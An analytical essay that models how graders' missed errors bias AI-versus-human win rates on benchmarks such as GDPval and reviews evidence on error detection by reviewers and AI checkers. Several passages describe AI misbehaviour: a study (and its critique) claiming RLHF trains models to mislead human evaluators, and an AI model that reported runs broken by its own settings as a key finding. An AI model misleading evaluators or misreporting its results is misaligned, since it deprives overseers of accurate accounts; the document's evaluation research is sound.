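Suppose a grader compares an AI deliverable with a human one. An error is decisive if a grader who finds it in only one deliverable always prefers the other. The AI deliverable contains a decisive error with probability *a* and the human one with probability *h*, independently. The grader finds an existing decisive error with probability *d*<sub>A</sub> in the AI deliverable and *d*<sub>H</sub> in the human one.

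When graders find a decisive error in both deliverables or in neither, they choose by visible quality, meaning everything else they notice, such as layout and clear writing. In these cases, the AI wins with probability *s*.

The grader finds an error in the AI deliverable with probability *x* = *a*·*d*<sub>A</sub> and in the human one with probability *y* = *h*·*d*<sub>H</sub>. This gives four possible outcomes:

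| Where the grader finds a decisive error | Probability | Chance that the AI wins |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the AI deliverable | *x*(1 − *y*) | 0 |
| Only in the human deliverable | *y*(1 − *x*) | 1 |
| In both | *xy* | *s* |
| In neither | (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) | *s* |

Multiplying each probability by the AI's chance of winning and adding the results gives the recorded win rate, *W*:

*W* = *s* + (1 − *s*)·*h*·*d*<sub>H</sub> − *s*·*a*·*d*<sub>A</sub> + (2*s* − 1)·*a*·*h*·*d*<sub>A</sub>·*d*<sub>H</sub>

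The first term in the formula is the AI's win rate on visible quality. The second term adds the comparisons the AI wins only because graders find an error in the human work, and the third subtracts those it loses because graders find an error in the AI's work. The last term corrects for comparisons where graders find errors in both. Setting both detection rates to 1 gives the win rate if graders found every error. The bias is the recorded win rate minus that rate.

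### 1,000 comparisons

Suppose 40% of the AI deliverables and 20% of the human ones contain a decisive error, the AI wins 60% of the time on visible quality, and graders find half of the errors on each side. In 1,000 comparisons, the average results would be:

| Where graders find a decisive error | Comparisons as recorded | AI wins | Comparisons with all errors known | AI wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
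| Only in the AI deliverable | 180 | 0 | 320 | 0 |
| Only in the human deliverable | 80 | 80 | 120 | 120 |
| In both | 20 | 12 | 80 | 48 |
| In neither | 720 | 432 | 480 | 288 |
| Total | 1,000 | 524 | 1,000 | 456 |

The recorded win rate is 52.4%, so the AI appears slightly better than the professionals. If all errors were known, the win rate would be 45.6% and the professionals would be ahead.

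A difference of this size also affects estimates of how much time AI saves. In one scenario that Patwardhan and colleagues analysed, a professional spends 109 minutes reviewing the AI's work and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole 404-minute task themselves. They used the win rate as the chance that the AI's work is good enough. If we ignore the few minutes the AI takes, a win rate of 52.4% implies an average saving of 103 minutes per task, while 45.6% implies 75 minutes. Neither figure includes the harm from an error that reaches the client.

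Medical researchers use a similar rule to compare treatments. *The win ratio in cardiology trials* (Pocock, Gregson and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that pairs every patient on a new treatment with every patient in the control group. It compares each pair on the most serious outcome first, usually death, and moves to a less serious one only if the pair is tied. In a trial with 530 heart-failure patients, 69.5% of pairs were still tied after researchers had compared deaths and heart-failure events, so changes in a symptom score contributed most to the result. Similarly, visible quality decides 74% of the comparisons in the example as recorded, but would decide only 56% if all errors were known.

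*Estimation and Inference for Win Measures with Multiple Ordinal Endpoints* (Liu, Barnhart and colleagues, 2026) explains that counting pairs of patients with missing outcomes as ties can bias a clinical trial's result, even when the outcomes are missing purely by chance. The paper's correction gives more weight to patients whose outcomes are known. Graders can't apply it directly because they can't tell a deliverable with a missed error from one without errors.

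### Which way does the bias go?

In this model, missing an AI error can only help the AI, and missing a human error can only hurt it. The direction of the bias depends on which effect is larger:

| AI work with a decisive error (*a*) | Human work with one (*h*) | AI wins on visible quality (*s*) | AI errors found (*d*<sub>A</sub>) | Human errors found (*d*<sub>H</sub>) | Recorded win rate | With all errors known |
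|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 52.4% | 45.6% |
| 40% | 20% | 60% | 30% | 50% | 57.0% | 45.6% |
| 30% | 30% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 57.5% | 55.8% |
| 10% | 30% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 55.0% | 60.0% |

In the third row, missed errors raise the AI's win rate slightly, even though both sides make errors equally often and graders find them at the same rate. The AI wins 60% of comparisons on visible quality, so missing an AI error usually turns a loss into a win. Missing a human error turns an AI win into a loss only in the 40% of comparisons the AI would lose on visible quality. In the last row, visible quality favors neither side and the human work has more errors, so missed errors make the AI's win rate too low.

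If graders find the same share *d* of the errors on both sides, and miss some, the bias favors the AI when

*s*·*a* > (1 − *s*)·*h* + (2*s* − 1)·*a*·*h*·(1 + *d*)

The last term is usually small. Without it, the condition is that *a*/*h* must be greater than (1 − *s*)/*s*. When *s* is 50%, the last term is zero, so the bias favors whichever side makes more errors. When *s* is 60%, the bias favors the AI unless its error rate is below roughly two thirds of the human rate, so an AI system that produces attractive work can benefit from missed errors even if it makes somewhat fewer errors than people do. A system with poor formatting that wins only 40% of the time on visible quality would benefit only if it made more than about one and a half times as many errors as people.

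Equal detection rates are enough to avoid bias in some other measurements. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies* simulated tests that miss some infections. The estimated effect of a vaccine had almost no bias when the tests missed the same share of infections in vaccinated and unvaccinated people and raised no false alarms. Graders in the first example also get the ratio of error rates right, since they find decisive errors in 20% of the AI deliverables and 10% of the human ones, and the true ratio is two to one. The win rate is still wrong because graders decide by visible quality whenever they miss the only decisive error.

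A formula in Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, implies that random misjudgement pulls a win rate toward 50%. Missed errors, by contrast, can push it either way. Averaging over more graders' judgements makes the recorded rate more precise but doesn't remove the bias, because the added graders miss errors at the same average rate.

### What if AI errors are harder to find?

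When graders find only 30% of the AI's errors but still find 50% of the human ones, the recorded rate in the first example rises from 52.4% to 57.0%, and the bias grows from 6.8 to 11.4 percentage points. If the AI's errors are easier to find and graders catch 70% of them, the recorded rate is 47.8%, which is still too high. Graders would have to catch about 79% of the AI's errors to cancel the bias in this example.

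Some evidence, though disputed, suggests that AI training can make errors harder to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. They gave evaluators three minutes to judge an AI's answer to a question about a long passage. In one version of the experiment, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it. The training barely increased the share of correct answers.

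*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique from ICLR Blogposts, found serious bugs in the original study's training. The software cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the model that scored answers during training didn't see the passages. When the critics fixed these problems and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% instead of making the model more misleading. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. They still consider it plausible that RLHF can teach models to mislead people, but the original experiment is weak evidence of the size of that risk.

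Writing style may also affect how many errors graders find. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive AI answers sounded and found that this strongly biased people's judgements of factual accuracy. If AI deliverables sound more confident than human ones, graders may find a smaller share of the AI's errors.

The same judge can also be better at assessing one author's work than another's. Fiedler measured how well an AI judge told right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On biology questions, the judge scored 0.38 for answers from one AI model and 0.09 for answers from another. Human graders' accuracy may not vary this much between authors, but a detection rate measured on human work could still be wrong for AI work.

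### What happens as AI errors become rarer?

Suppose the AI in the first example improves until it makes no decisive errors, while everything else stays the same:

| AI deliverables with a decisive error | Recorded win rate | With all errors known | Bias in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52.4% | 45.6% | +6.8 |
| 30% | 55.3% | 51.2% | +4.1 |
| 20% | 58.2% | 56.8% | +1.4 |
| 10% | 61.1% | 62.4% | −1.3 |
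| 0% | 64.0% | 68.0% | −4.0 |

The bias changes direction when the AI's error rate falls to about 15%, a little under the human rate of 20%. Below 15%, the main effect of missed errors is that mistakes in the human work go unnoticed.

The recorded rate also understates the AI's progress. When the AI's error rate falls from 40% to 10%, the win rate it would get if graders caught every error rises by 16.8 points, but the recorded rate rises by only 8.7. Graders were missing half of the AI's errors, so removing those errors doesn't raise the recorded rate.

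The table assumes that graders always find 50% of errors. If they find a smaller share as errors become rarer, the result depends on whose errors they miss. Suppose the AI's error rate is 10%, and graders find only 30% of its errors but still find half of the human ones. The recorded win rate is 62.3%, almost the same as the 62.4% they would record if they knew of every error. However, graders who don't know which deliverable is the AI's would probably check both less carefully. If they find 30% of the errors in both, the recorded win rate is 60.6%, or 1.8 points too low.

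### Hard tasks and false alarms

The AI and the professional may both make decisive errors on difficult tasks, so their errors may not be independent. In the most extreme version of the first example, the professional makes a decisive error only on tasks where the AI does too. The recorded rate is then 53.0%, but it would be 48.0% if all errors were known. The bias falls from 6.8 to 5.0 points, because more of the AI's errors occur in comparisons where the human work is also wrong.

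False alarms matter less here. If graders wrongly see a decisive error in 5% of the deliverables that don't contain one, the recorded rate in the first example is still 52.4%. False alarms would matter more if graders raised them more often for one side, for example because they distrusted a style they associated with AI.

### Several errors in one deliverable

A grader who finds one decisive error has a reason to reject the deliverable, and the chance of finding at least one rises with the number of errors. With three errors and an independent 50% chance of finding each, that chance is 1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup>, or 87.5%. At the pooled laboratory rate of 63%, the same calculation gives a reviewer a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three errors in the purchase package.

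Suppose every deliverable with a decisive error in the first example has three of them. The recorded rate falls to 47.2%, only 1.6 points too high. If flawed AI deliverables have three errors each but flawed human ones have one, the recorded rate is 43.7%, which is 1.9 points too low. This happens because graders recognise most of the flawed AI deliverables but only half of the flawed human ones.

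These calculations may overestimate how much extra errors reduce the bias, because the chances of finding errors in the same deliverable often aren't independent. Suppose half of the graders check every formula and the other half check none. There is then a 50% chance that a grader finds a single formula error, and the same chance that they find at least one of three. The bias would be the same with three errors as with one.

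Graders might instead compare the number of errors they find, rather than reject a deliverable for any single error. Suppose the AI deliverable has three errors, the human one has one, and graders have a 50% chance of finding each. If they prefer the deliverable with fewer known errors and break ties by visible quality, the AI wins 21% of these comparisons. It would win none if graders found every error. Unlike under the rejection rule, the result here depends on whether finding one error makes a grader less likely to find the next.

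### Errors that matter but don't decide the comparison

Graders may forgive a serious error if the rest of the deliverable is much better. Suppose that an error found in only one deliverable decides the comparison with probability *k*, and that graders otherwise choose by visible quality. The recorded rate is then

*s* + *k*·(*W* − *s*)

where *W* is the rate from the original formula. The rate with all errors known moves toward *s* in the same way, so the bias shrinks in proportion to *k*. If *k* is 50% in the first example, the recorded rate is 56.2% and the rate with all errors known is 52.8%. The bias is 3.4 points, half of what it was.

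This may be closer to how people choose. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* also found that people gave too little weight to factual errors in their overall preferences. But its evidence comes from shorter AI answers, and an experienced accountant may be less forgiving of a wrong total in a valuation.

An error can do just as much harm even when missing it biases the win rate less. If graders would forgive the bad total in the purchase package because the report is well written, missing it has little effect on the win rate, but the investor could still pay $2.72 million too much.

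### Ties

The model so far has no ties. To add them, suppose that when graders choose by visible quality, the AI wins 50% of the time, ties 20% and loses 30%. If a tie counts as half a win, *s* is still 60% and the results don't change. But studies count ties in different ways, and the choice affects the size of the bias:

| How ties count | Recorded | With all errors known | Bias in percentage points |
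|---|---|---|---|
| As losses (win rate) | 45.0% | 40.0% | +5.0 |
| As half a win | 52.4% | 45.6% | +6.8 |
| Left out | 52.8% | 45.0% | +7.8 |
| As wins (win-or-tie rate) | 59.8% | 51.2% | +8.6 |

The win-or-tie rate, GDPval's headline figure, has the largest bias in this example. A grader who misses the AI's only decisive error may record a tie instead of a loss, and this measure counts ties as successes. When the AI makes fewer errors than people, the win-or-tie rate can be less biased than the win rate. Suppose 10% of the AI deliverables and 30% of the human ones contain a decisive error, and that judging on visible quality would give each side 40% wins, with 20% ties. Missed errors then lower the win rate by about 6.5 points but the win-or-tie rate by only 3.5.

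Other studies use the remaining two methods. *CoArena* (2026), a system for comparing AI agents, counts a tie as half a win for each side. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) leaves ties out of its main analysis.

A tie doesn't necessarily mean two deliverables are equally good. In the first example, about 30% of the recorded ties are between a deliverable with a decisive error and one without. Chatbot comparisons also suggest that ties are a poor guide to equal quality. In three datasets where 30% to 40% of comparisons were ties, *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that ratings predicted outcomes slightly better when the ratings were not updated after ties.

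Graders may also call a tie when they find decisive errors in both deliverables. CoArena, for example, lets judges mark both as unacceptable and counts this as a tie. If the first example used this rule and counted each tie as half a win, the recorded win rate would be 52.2%, and the rate with all errors known would be 44.8%. The bias rises from 6.8 to 7.4 points because graders who miss half the errors on each side recognise only a quarter of the pairs in which both deliverables are unacceptable.

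## How far have missed errors raised published win rates?

Nobody seems to have measured how much missed errors have raised published win rates, so any estimate has to rely on indirect evidence. For the best GDPval score of April 2026, that evidence is consistent with an increase of anywhere from almost zero to about ten percentage points.

### GDPval scores since 2025

In September 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues reported that the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with human work. Seven months later, OpenAI reported a score of 84.9% for its new model in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). The February score in this table comes from Brand and Burnham's review of three AI tests, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026).

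| Model | Date of report | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | February 2026 | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

OpenAI has since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which would probably score higher.

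The public leaderboard that the research group Epoch AI draws on reports both wins alone and wins plus ties, and the gap between two models can depend on which measure is used. In February, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2 won 50% and tied 21%. The Pro version therefore led by ten percentage points on wins alone but by three when ties were included.

Less is known about the grading behind the later scores. Brand and Burnham note that nobody has stated how many graders took part. They also don't know what, if anything, OpenAI does to get graders to judge as a paying customer would rather than by superficial features. They found that about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has now passed, such as a request for an energy market outlook for the first half of 2025. A newer model with web access can look up what happened, so hindsight may explain a small part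 of the rise in scores.

### The second look at GPT-5's losses

The closest thing to direct evidence is the second review of GPT-5's losses. Experts most often rated the AI's work "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% they judged the AI's work better. Only about 3% were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

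Patwardhan and colleagues note that the 23% roughly matches the usual level of disagreement between graders, so much of it may be difference of opinion rather than a sign that graders underrated GPT-5. Suppose a model loses 60 of 100 comparisons, which is close to GPT-5's record. If a second group of experts awards it 23% of those losses, or about 14, its score rises from 40% to 54%. But if the experts also re-examine the 40 successes and reverse the same share, about nine become losses, and the score is only 45%.

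Reviewing only the losses can only raise the score, because the review leaves out any wins that depended on a missed error. The 3% catastrophic rate among losses doesn't apply to wins. Graders usually mark a deliverable as a loss when they notice a dangerous error, so wins should contain fewer such errors, and most of those should be ones that graders overlooked.

The GDPval paper describes no matching review of the wins, and nobody else seems to have published one. The Remote Labor Index team audited the AI deliverables that its evaluators had accepted, but that test covers different work, and AI has rarely succeeded on it, so there are few successes to audit.

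### How much does visible quality move the score?

One experiment in the GDPval paper gives a rough idea of how much appearance matters to graders. The team gave GPT-5 a longer prompt, aimed mainly at layout, with instructions to convert every page to an image and look for formatting faults before submitting. Stray black squares disappeared from its PDFs, the share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Better formatting may not explain the whole gain, because the prompt also included an instruction to compare the work with the request.

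GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy and Claude Opus 4.1 on appearance, yet Claude had the higher overall score. This could have happened because graders overlooked errors and chose by layout, or because they found every error but objected more to GPT-5's black squares, which were real faults that a client would also notice.

Claude led on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, while GPT-5 led on plain text, where win rates were low overall. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so the tasks differ in more than file format. Missed errors could also contribute to the pattern, because a wrong formula in a workbook is harder to notice than a wrong sentence in an email, but this comparison can't separate their effect from that of occupation.

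Missed errors don't explain the results by task length as easily. Win rates were highest on tasks that take a professional less than two hours and fell steadily on longer ones. Graders probably overlook more errors in longer deliverables, which would tend to help an AI that makes more errors on them. If this did help the AI on long tasks, the difficulty of those tasks outweighed the benefit.

### Why do other tests give much lower scores?

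AI scores far worse on some other tests of professional work. If those tests simply caught errors that GDPval's graders missed, the difference would show how inflated GDPval is. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham compared three of them:

| Test | Best score | How the work is judged | Average time for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 74% | Expert compares it with human work | 7 hours |
| APEX-Agents | 30% | AI checks it against a list of facts | 2 hours |
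| Remote Labor Index | 4% | Expert compares it with human work | 29 hours |

Missed errors are a poor explanation for the 70-point gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. In both, experts judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. Evaluators in the original Remote Labor Index study spent about 11 minutes on each decision, compared with over an hour in GDPval. They had less time to find errors but still rejected nearly all of the AI's work.

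The type of work is a better explanation. The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of multimedia projects, such as 3D models and animations, and AI models are generally weaker at these than at text. Some agents also had to work without standard programs such as Photoshop. Missed errors may still play a part, because the index included only projects that people could judge by looking or listening. A badly drawn earbud is easier to notice than a wrong total in a workbook.

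APEX-Agents is closer to GDPval in subject, with tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Its tasks take people less time than GDPval's, so length can't explain the lower score. But the test's makers revised the tasks to make them harder for AI models, mixed many irrelevant files with the relevant ones and allowed no web access. The best agent passed 16% of the tasks in MBABench-2.0, which is also stricter than a comparison with human work because one wrong answer fails a whole workbook. Professionals might fail many tasks on either test too.

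### Epoch AI's hand-graded tasks

Epoch AI ran tests in October and November 2026 with newer models than GPT-5.5, so the age of the models can't explain the low results. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks from the group's own work, including designing graphics and planning research. Each model had about as much background information as a new employee and attempted each task once, without human help.

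The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write that every output would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

A grader could easily miss one of the failures. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models. The finding would look reasonable to someone who read only the write-up. To see that it was wrong, a reader had to know how such experiments work and check the settings.

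*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task in the November results. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% when graded by hand, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

These results and a win-or-tie rate of 84.9% can both be true because the standards are different. A GDPval deliverable succeeds if it is at least as good as one professional's attempt, whereas an Epoch AI deliverable has to be good enough to use. If the AI's work and the professional's both need revision, the AI's can succeed on GDPval and still fail Epoch AI's test. The standard mattered even within the November round, where two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level of a contractor but not of an employee.

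Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough for the group to start automating it. Removing such tasks is a sensible way to track what AI still can't do, but it lowers the average score. Because the remaining tasks are few and all come from one organisation, they can't be used to estimate what share of GDPval's wins contain hidden errors.

### Do experts rate AI work more highly as a whole than in detail?

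If missed errors inflate overall verdicts, AI work should do worse when experts check it point by point. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge peer reviews both overall and point by point. The reviews covered 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Each paper had up to three reviews by people and one by each of three AI models.

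The reviews contained 2,960 criticisms. The scientists judged whether each one was correct and significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They then picked the best and worst human reviews of each paper and said which AI reviews were at least as good. Assessing one paper took 4.3 hours on average, far longer than a GDPval comparison.

| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported | At least as good overall as the best human review |
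|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% | 30.3% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% | – |

The overall verdicts were less favourable to the AI than the combined point-by-point scores. GPT-5.2 had a clearly higher share of criticisms that passed all three checks than the best human reviewer, but the scientists rated its review at least as good overall in slightly less than half of their assessments. Claude and Gemini were statistically level with the best human on that share, but their reviews matched the best human's in only about three in ten assessments.

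The number of criticisms may explain some of this. Kim and colleagues limited the AI models to five criticisms per paper, and the models made about four on average, while human reviewers made about nine. A scientist could reasonably prefer a longer review that covered more problems, even if a smaller share of its points were excellent.

The study is therefore some evidence against the idea that experts generally overrate AI work when they judge it as a whole. It is much weaker evidence about missed errors, because the scientists gave their overall verdicts after checking every criticism and already knew which ones they considered wrong. GDPval graders don't have a list of errors like this when they judge. Even with such careful checking, two scientists who judged the same criticism disagreed 14% of the time about whether it was correct.

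### Could human errors make the scores fair?

Graders miss errors in human work too, and audits have found errors in most of the workbooks that organisations use. If the human deliverables in GDPval contain as many hidden errors as the AI ones, the published win rates might be fair, or even too low. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost analysis doesn't account for the possibility that the human deliverable is unsatisfactory.

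The peer-review study supports part of this argument. About 8% of the best human reviewers' criticisms were wrong or unclear, compared with 21% of the worst reviewers' and between 14% and 18% of the AI models'. AI's relative error rate therefore depends heavily on which professionals it is compared with.

GDPval's human work is probably better than average. Experienced professionals produced it, and each task went through at least three rounds of human review, and five on average, with revisions between rounds. But these reviews focused on whether the task was realistic, clear and possible to complete. The paper doesn't report that anyone redid the calculations in the human deliverables.

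Even equal error rates would not make the 2026 score fair. The next table applies the win-rate formula to both GDPval records, counting ties as successes for the AI and assuming that graders find half of the decisive errors on each side:

| AI work with a decisive error | Human work with one | Bias in the 47.6% score | Bias in the 84.9% score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | +2.5 points | +7.7 points |
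| 20% | 20% | −0.4 points | +6.0 points |
| 10% | 30% | −6.4 points | +0.7 points |
| 10% | 50% | −13.8 points | −2.3 points |

When the AI succeeds about half the time, missed errors in the AI and human work nearly cancel out if they are equally common. At a success rate of 84.9%, missed errors in the AI's work affect the rate more, because finding one usually turns a success into a loss, whereas finding a human error seldom changes the result. If 10% of the AI deliverables contained a decisive error, about 35% of the human ones would need one for the 84.9% to be accurate. That is possible, given what auditors have found in ordinary workbooks, but it would be a high rate for work by experienced professionals.

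Even the direction of the bias in the 2025 score is unknown. AI models of that time probably made more errors than later ones, which would favor the first two rows, but nobody has counted the errors on either side.

### What size of effect is plausible?

GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate of 84.9% limits how large the bias can be. GPT-5.5 lost 15.1% of its comparisons, so graders rejected it for a decisive error in at most 15.1% of them. If graders found half of such errors, they missed one in at most about another 15.1% of comparisons, and GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate with all errors known would be at least 69.8%. Errors in the human work would make the bias smaller.

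The bias would reach that 15-point limit only if every loss came from a decisive error that a grader found. In the original study, models lost more often for other reasons, such as ignoring instructions or poor formatting. If a third of GPT-5.5's losses came from decisive errors, the bias would be 4.5 points at a detection rate of 50% and 10.5 points at 30%. These figures again leave out human errors, and the 30% rate is a guess at how often graders might find errors in large packages.

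Missed errors may therefore have raised the 84.9% score by zero to ten points, and about five is a reasonable middle estimate. Chance could matter as much, because the margin of error would be nearly five points in either direction if OpenAI used the 220 public tasks and graded each once.

Correcting for missed errors by ten points would still leave GPT-5.5 at about 75%, so an effect of that size can't explain most of the rise since 2025. But it could change the order of the leading models. GPT-5.5 was only 4.6 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, and graders could have created that gap by missing more of GPT-5.5's errors than of Claude's.

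## What helps reviewers find more errors?

Reviewers find far more errors of a given kind when someone tells them to look for that kind. Several reviewers who pool their lists also find more errors than one reviewer does. Links to the exact source passage probably help too. AI checkers find most of the planted errors in some tests, but experiments on people who use these checkers have had mixed results.

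### Why should reviewers pool their findings?

Suppose three people review a deliverable separately, and each has a 30% chance of finding a particular error. All three miss it 34% of the time (0.7<sup>3</sup>), so at least one finds it 66% of the time. If the team accepts an error only when at least two people report it, the chance falls to 22%, which is lower than a single reviewer's 30%.

| Each reviewer's chance of finding the error | At least one of three finds it | At least two of three find it |
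|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 22% |
| 50% | 88% | 50% |
| 63% | 95% | 69% |

A majority vote is more likely than a single reviewer to catch an error only if each reviewer has a better than 50% chance of finding it. Voting does reduce false alarms. If three reviewers each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly marking a correct figure, the chance that at least one marks it is 27%, but the chance that two or more do is only about 3%. A team can keep most of the errors its members find and still remove most false alarms by collecting every reported item and checking each one against the formula or the source.

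These calculations assume that reviewers miss errors independently. Suppose instead that each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each error in one half of the set and no chance of finding the rest, because nobody on the team knows the relevant rule. Each reviewer still finds 30% of the errors on average, but three reviewers together find 47% instead of 66%, and no number of similar reviewers would find more than half. Panko's groups of three students had a smaller shortfall, finding 83% of the errors when independence would have predicted 95%. Adding a tax specialist to a team of two accountants would therefore help more than adding a third accountant with the same training, at least for errors like the building deduction in the purchase package.

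### Do checklists work better than a simple instruction?

*Less is More* (2022) describes an online experiment in which 150 people, most of them software engineers, reviewed a code change with two planted security flaws. One flaw wrote sensitive user information to a log. The other protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. Some participants did an ordinary review. The researchers told the others to look for security problems and gave some of them a checklist as well.

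| What participants received | Found the logging flaw | Found the password flaw |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Instruction to look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Instruction and full checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Instruction and seven relevant checklist items | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

The instruction made a large difference, but adding checklists had no statistically significant further effect. People in the first group who missed the logging flaw most often said they had been concentrating on something else. Those who missed the password flaw most often said they lacked the knowledge to spot it, as did people who missed it despite the instruction. Directing reviewers' attention doesn't help if they don't know the relevant rule. For the purchase package, "open the guidance for each tax rule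 and check that it covers the asset" would probably work better than "look for tax errors".

Other trials have found no benefit from checklists. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), reviewers found 35% of the defects with a checklist and 43% without one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper cites two earlier experiments that found no advantage to using checklists when reviewing software requirements documents.

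Laitenberger and colleagues suggest some reasons why checklists may not help reviewers find more errors. People usually build checklists from past errors, so a checklist can draw attention away from new kinds of error. Many checklists also contain too many questions, don't explain how to answer them, and ask every reviewer to check everything.

Laitenberger's team tested an alternative to checklists that gives each reviewer a role and something to produce. Sixty professional developers at Bosch Telecom took part in 1998, in three runs of about 20 people. Each person inspected one piece of code with a checklist and another as either a code analyst or a tester. Depending on the role, they had to write down intermediate results, such as a description of what the code did or a set of test cases. An analyst and a tester then met to combine their findings.

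On average, the pairs found between 58% and 78% of the defects, depending on the run and the method. They found more with roles in all three runs. The difference was unlikely to be due to chance in two runs (p = 0.007 and 0.02) and borderline in the other (p = 0.10). Combined, the findings of all the pairs using roles covered every known defect in three of the six pieces of code and all but one in each of the other three.

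This study had no group that reviewed code in its usual way, so it can't show how much either method improves on ordinary practice. Results for related methods are less consistent. Laitenberger and colleagues mention one experiment in which students who read without any method found more defects than those with assigned questions, and two others that failed to confirm an earlier success. Giving reviewers different roles seems worth trying for business documents, with one person recalculating the workbook and another opening the sources, but it needs to be tested on that kind of work.

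### Does it help to link each claim to its source?

Linking every figure to the exact passage that supports it can help reviewers check more figures in the same time. If one of a report's 60 figures is invented and each takes three minutes to check, a reviewer has a 17% chance of finding the invented one in half an hour. If the links cut the time to one minute per figure, the reviewer can check 30 figures, and the chance rises to 50%.

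In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested an AI assistant that links its answers to evidence. Los Angeles courts handle thousands of debt cases in which the defendant never responds, and staff have to check whether each claim meets the legal requirements before a judge grants it. The researchers trained 66 law students to do this and randomly gave some of them the assistant, which indicated whether a case met each requirement and showed the quotations or tables behind its answer.

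To prevent invented quotations, the assistant first extracts passages from the case file. A program then searches the file for each passage and discards any it can't find, and the AI model writes its recommendation from the rest. This method could have exposed the $4.2 billion market figure in the purchase package, because no source contains it. It might not have exposed the tax deduction, because a real quotation can come from a rule that doesn't apply.

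Students with the assistant judged about 94% of the requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those without it, and spent 26% less time on each. The published rates imply that students with the assistant caught 75 of the 89 unmet requirements, while those without it caught 67. False alarms fell much more, from roughly 140 to 75, so most of the accuracy gain came from accepting valid claims. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some.

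The experiment had no group that received recommendations without links, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the links. Worledge and colleagues cite a more direct comparison by Nielsen's team, in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. AI highlighting of the original text cut working time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

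Even the students without AI did better than the court. The researchers found fatal defects in six of 92 sampled cases, and the court had approved all six. The unassisted students rejected 73% of cases with defects this serious. The students had a list of requirements, 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes per case, while court attorneys average four minutes. The list, the training or the extra time could explain the gap.

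The evidence for other forms of traceable work is weaker. Visible formulas made no discernible difference in Galletta's experiment. Built-in checks can save time if they compare a total with something independent, but reviewers have to test them too, because some checks in MBABench-2.0's workbooks could never report an error.

### How many planted errors do AI checkers find?

Researchers began studying language models as critics of AI work around 2022, and early results showed clear limits. In a 2024 test by Doddapaneni's team, five AI evaluators missed the damage in more than half of 2,400 deliberately altered answers, on average (cited in Song, 2026, *When Does a Second Model Help?*).

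Newer models do better. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, ten in each, and ran the papers through AI models and two commercial review tools between March and June 2026. The results included:

| System | Planted errors found | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
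| Refine.ink (commercial tool) | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with thinking | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial tool) | 30 | 125 |
| All systems combined | 93 | not reported |

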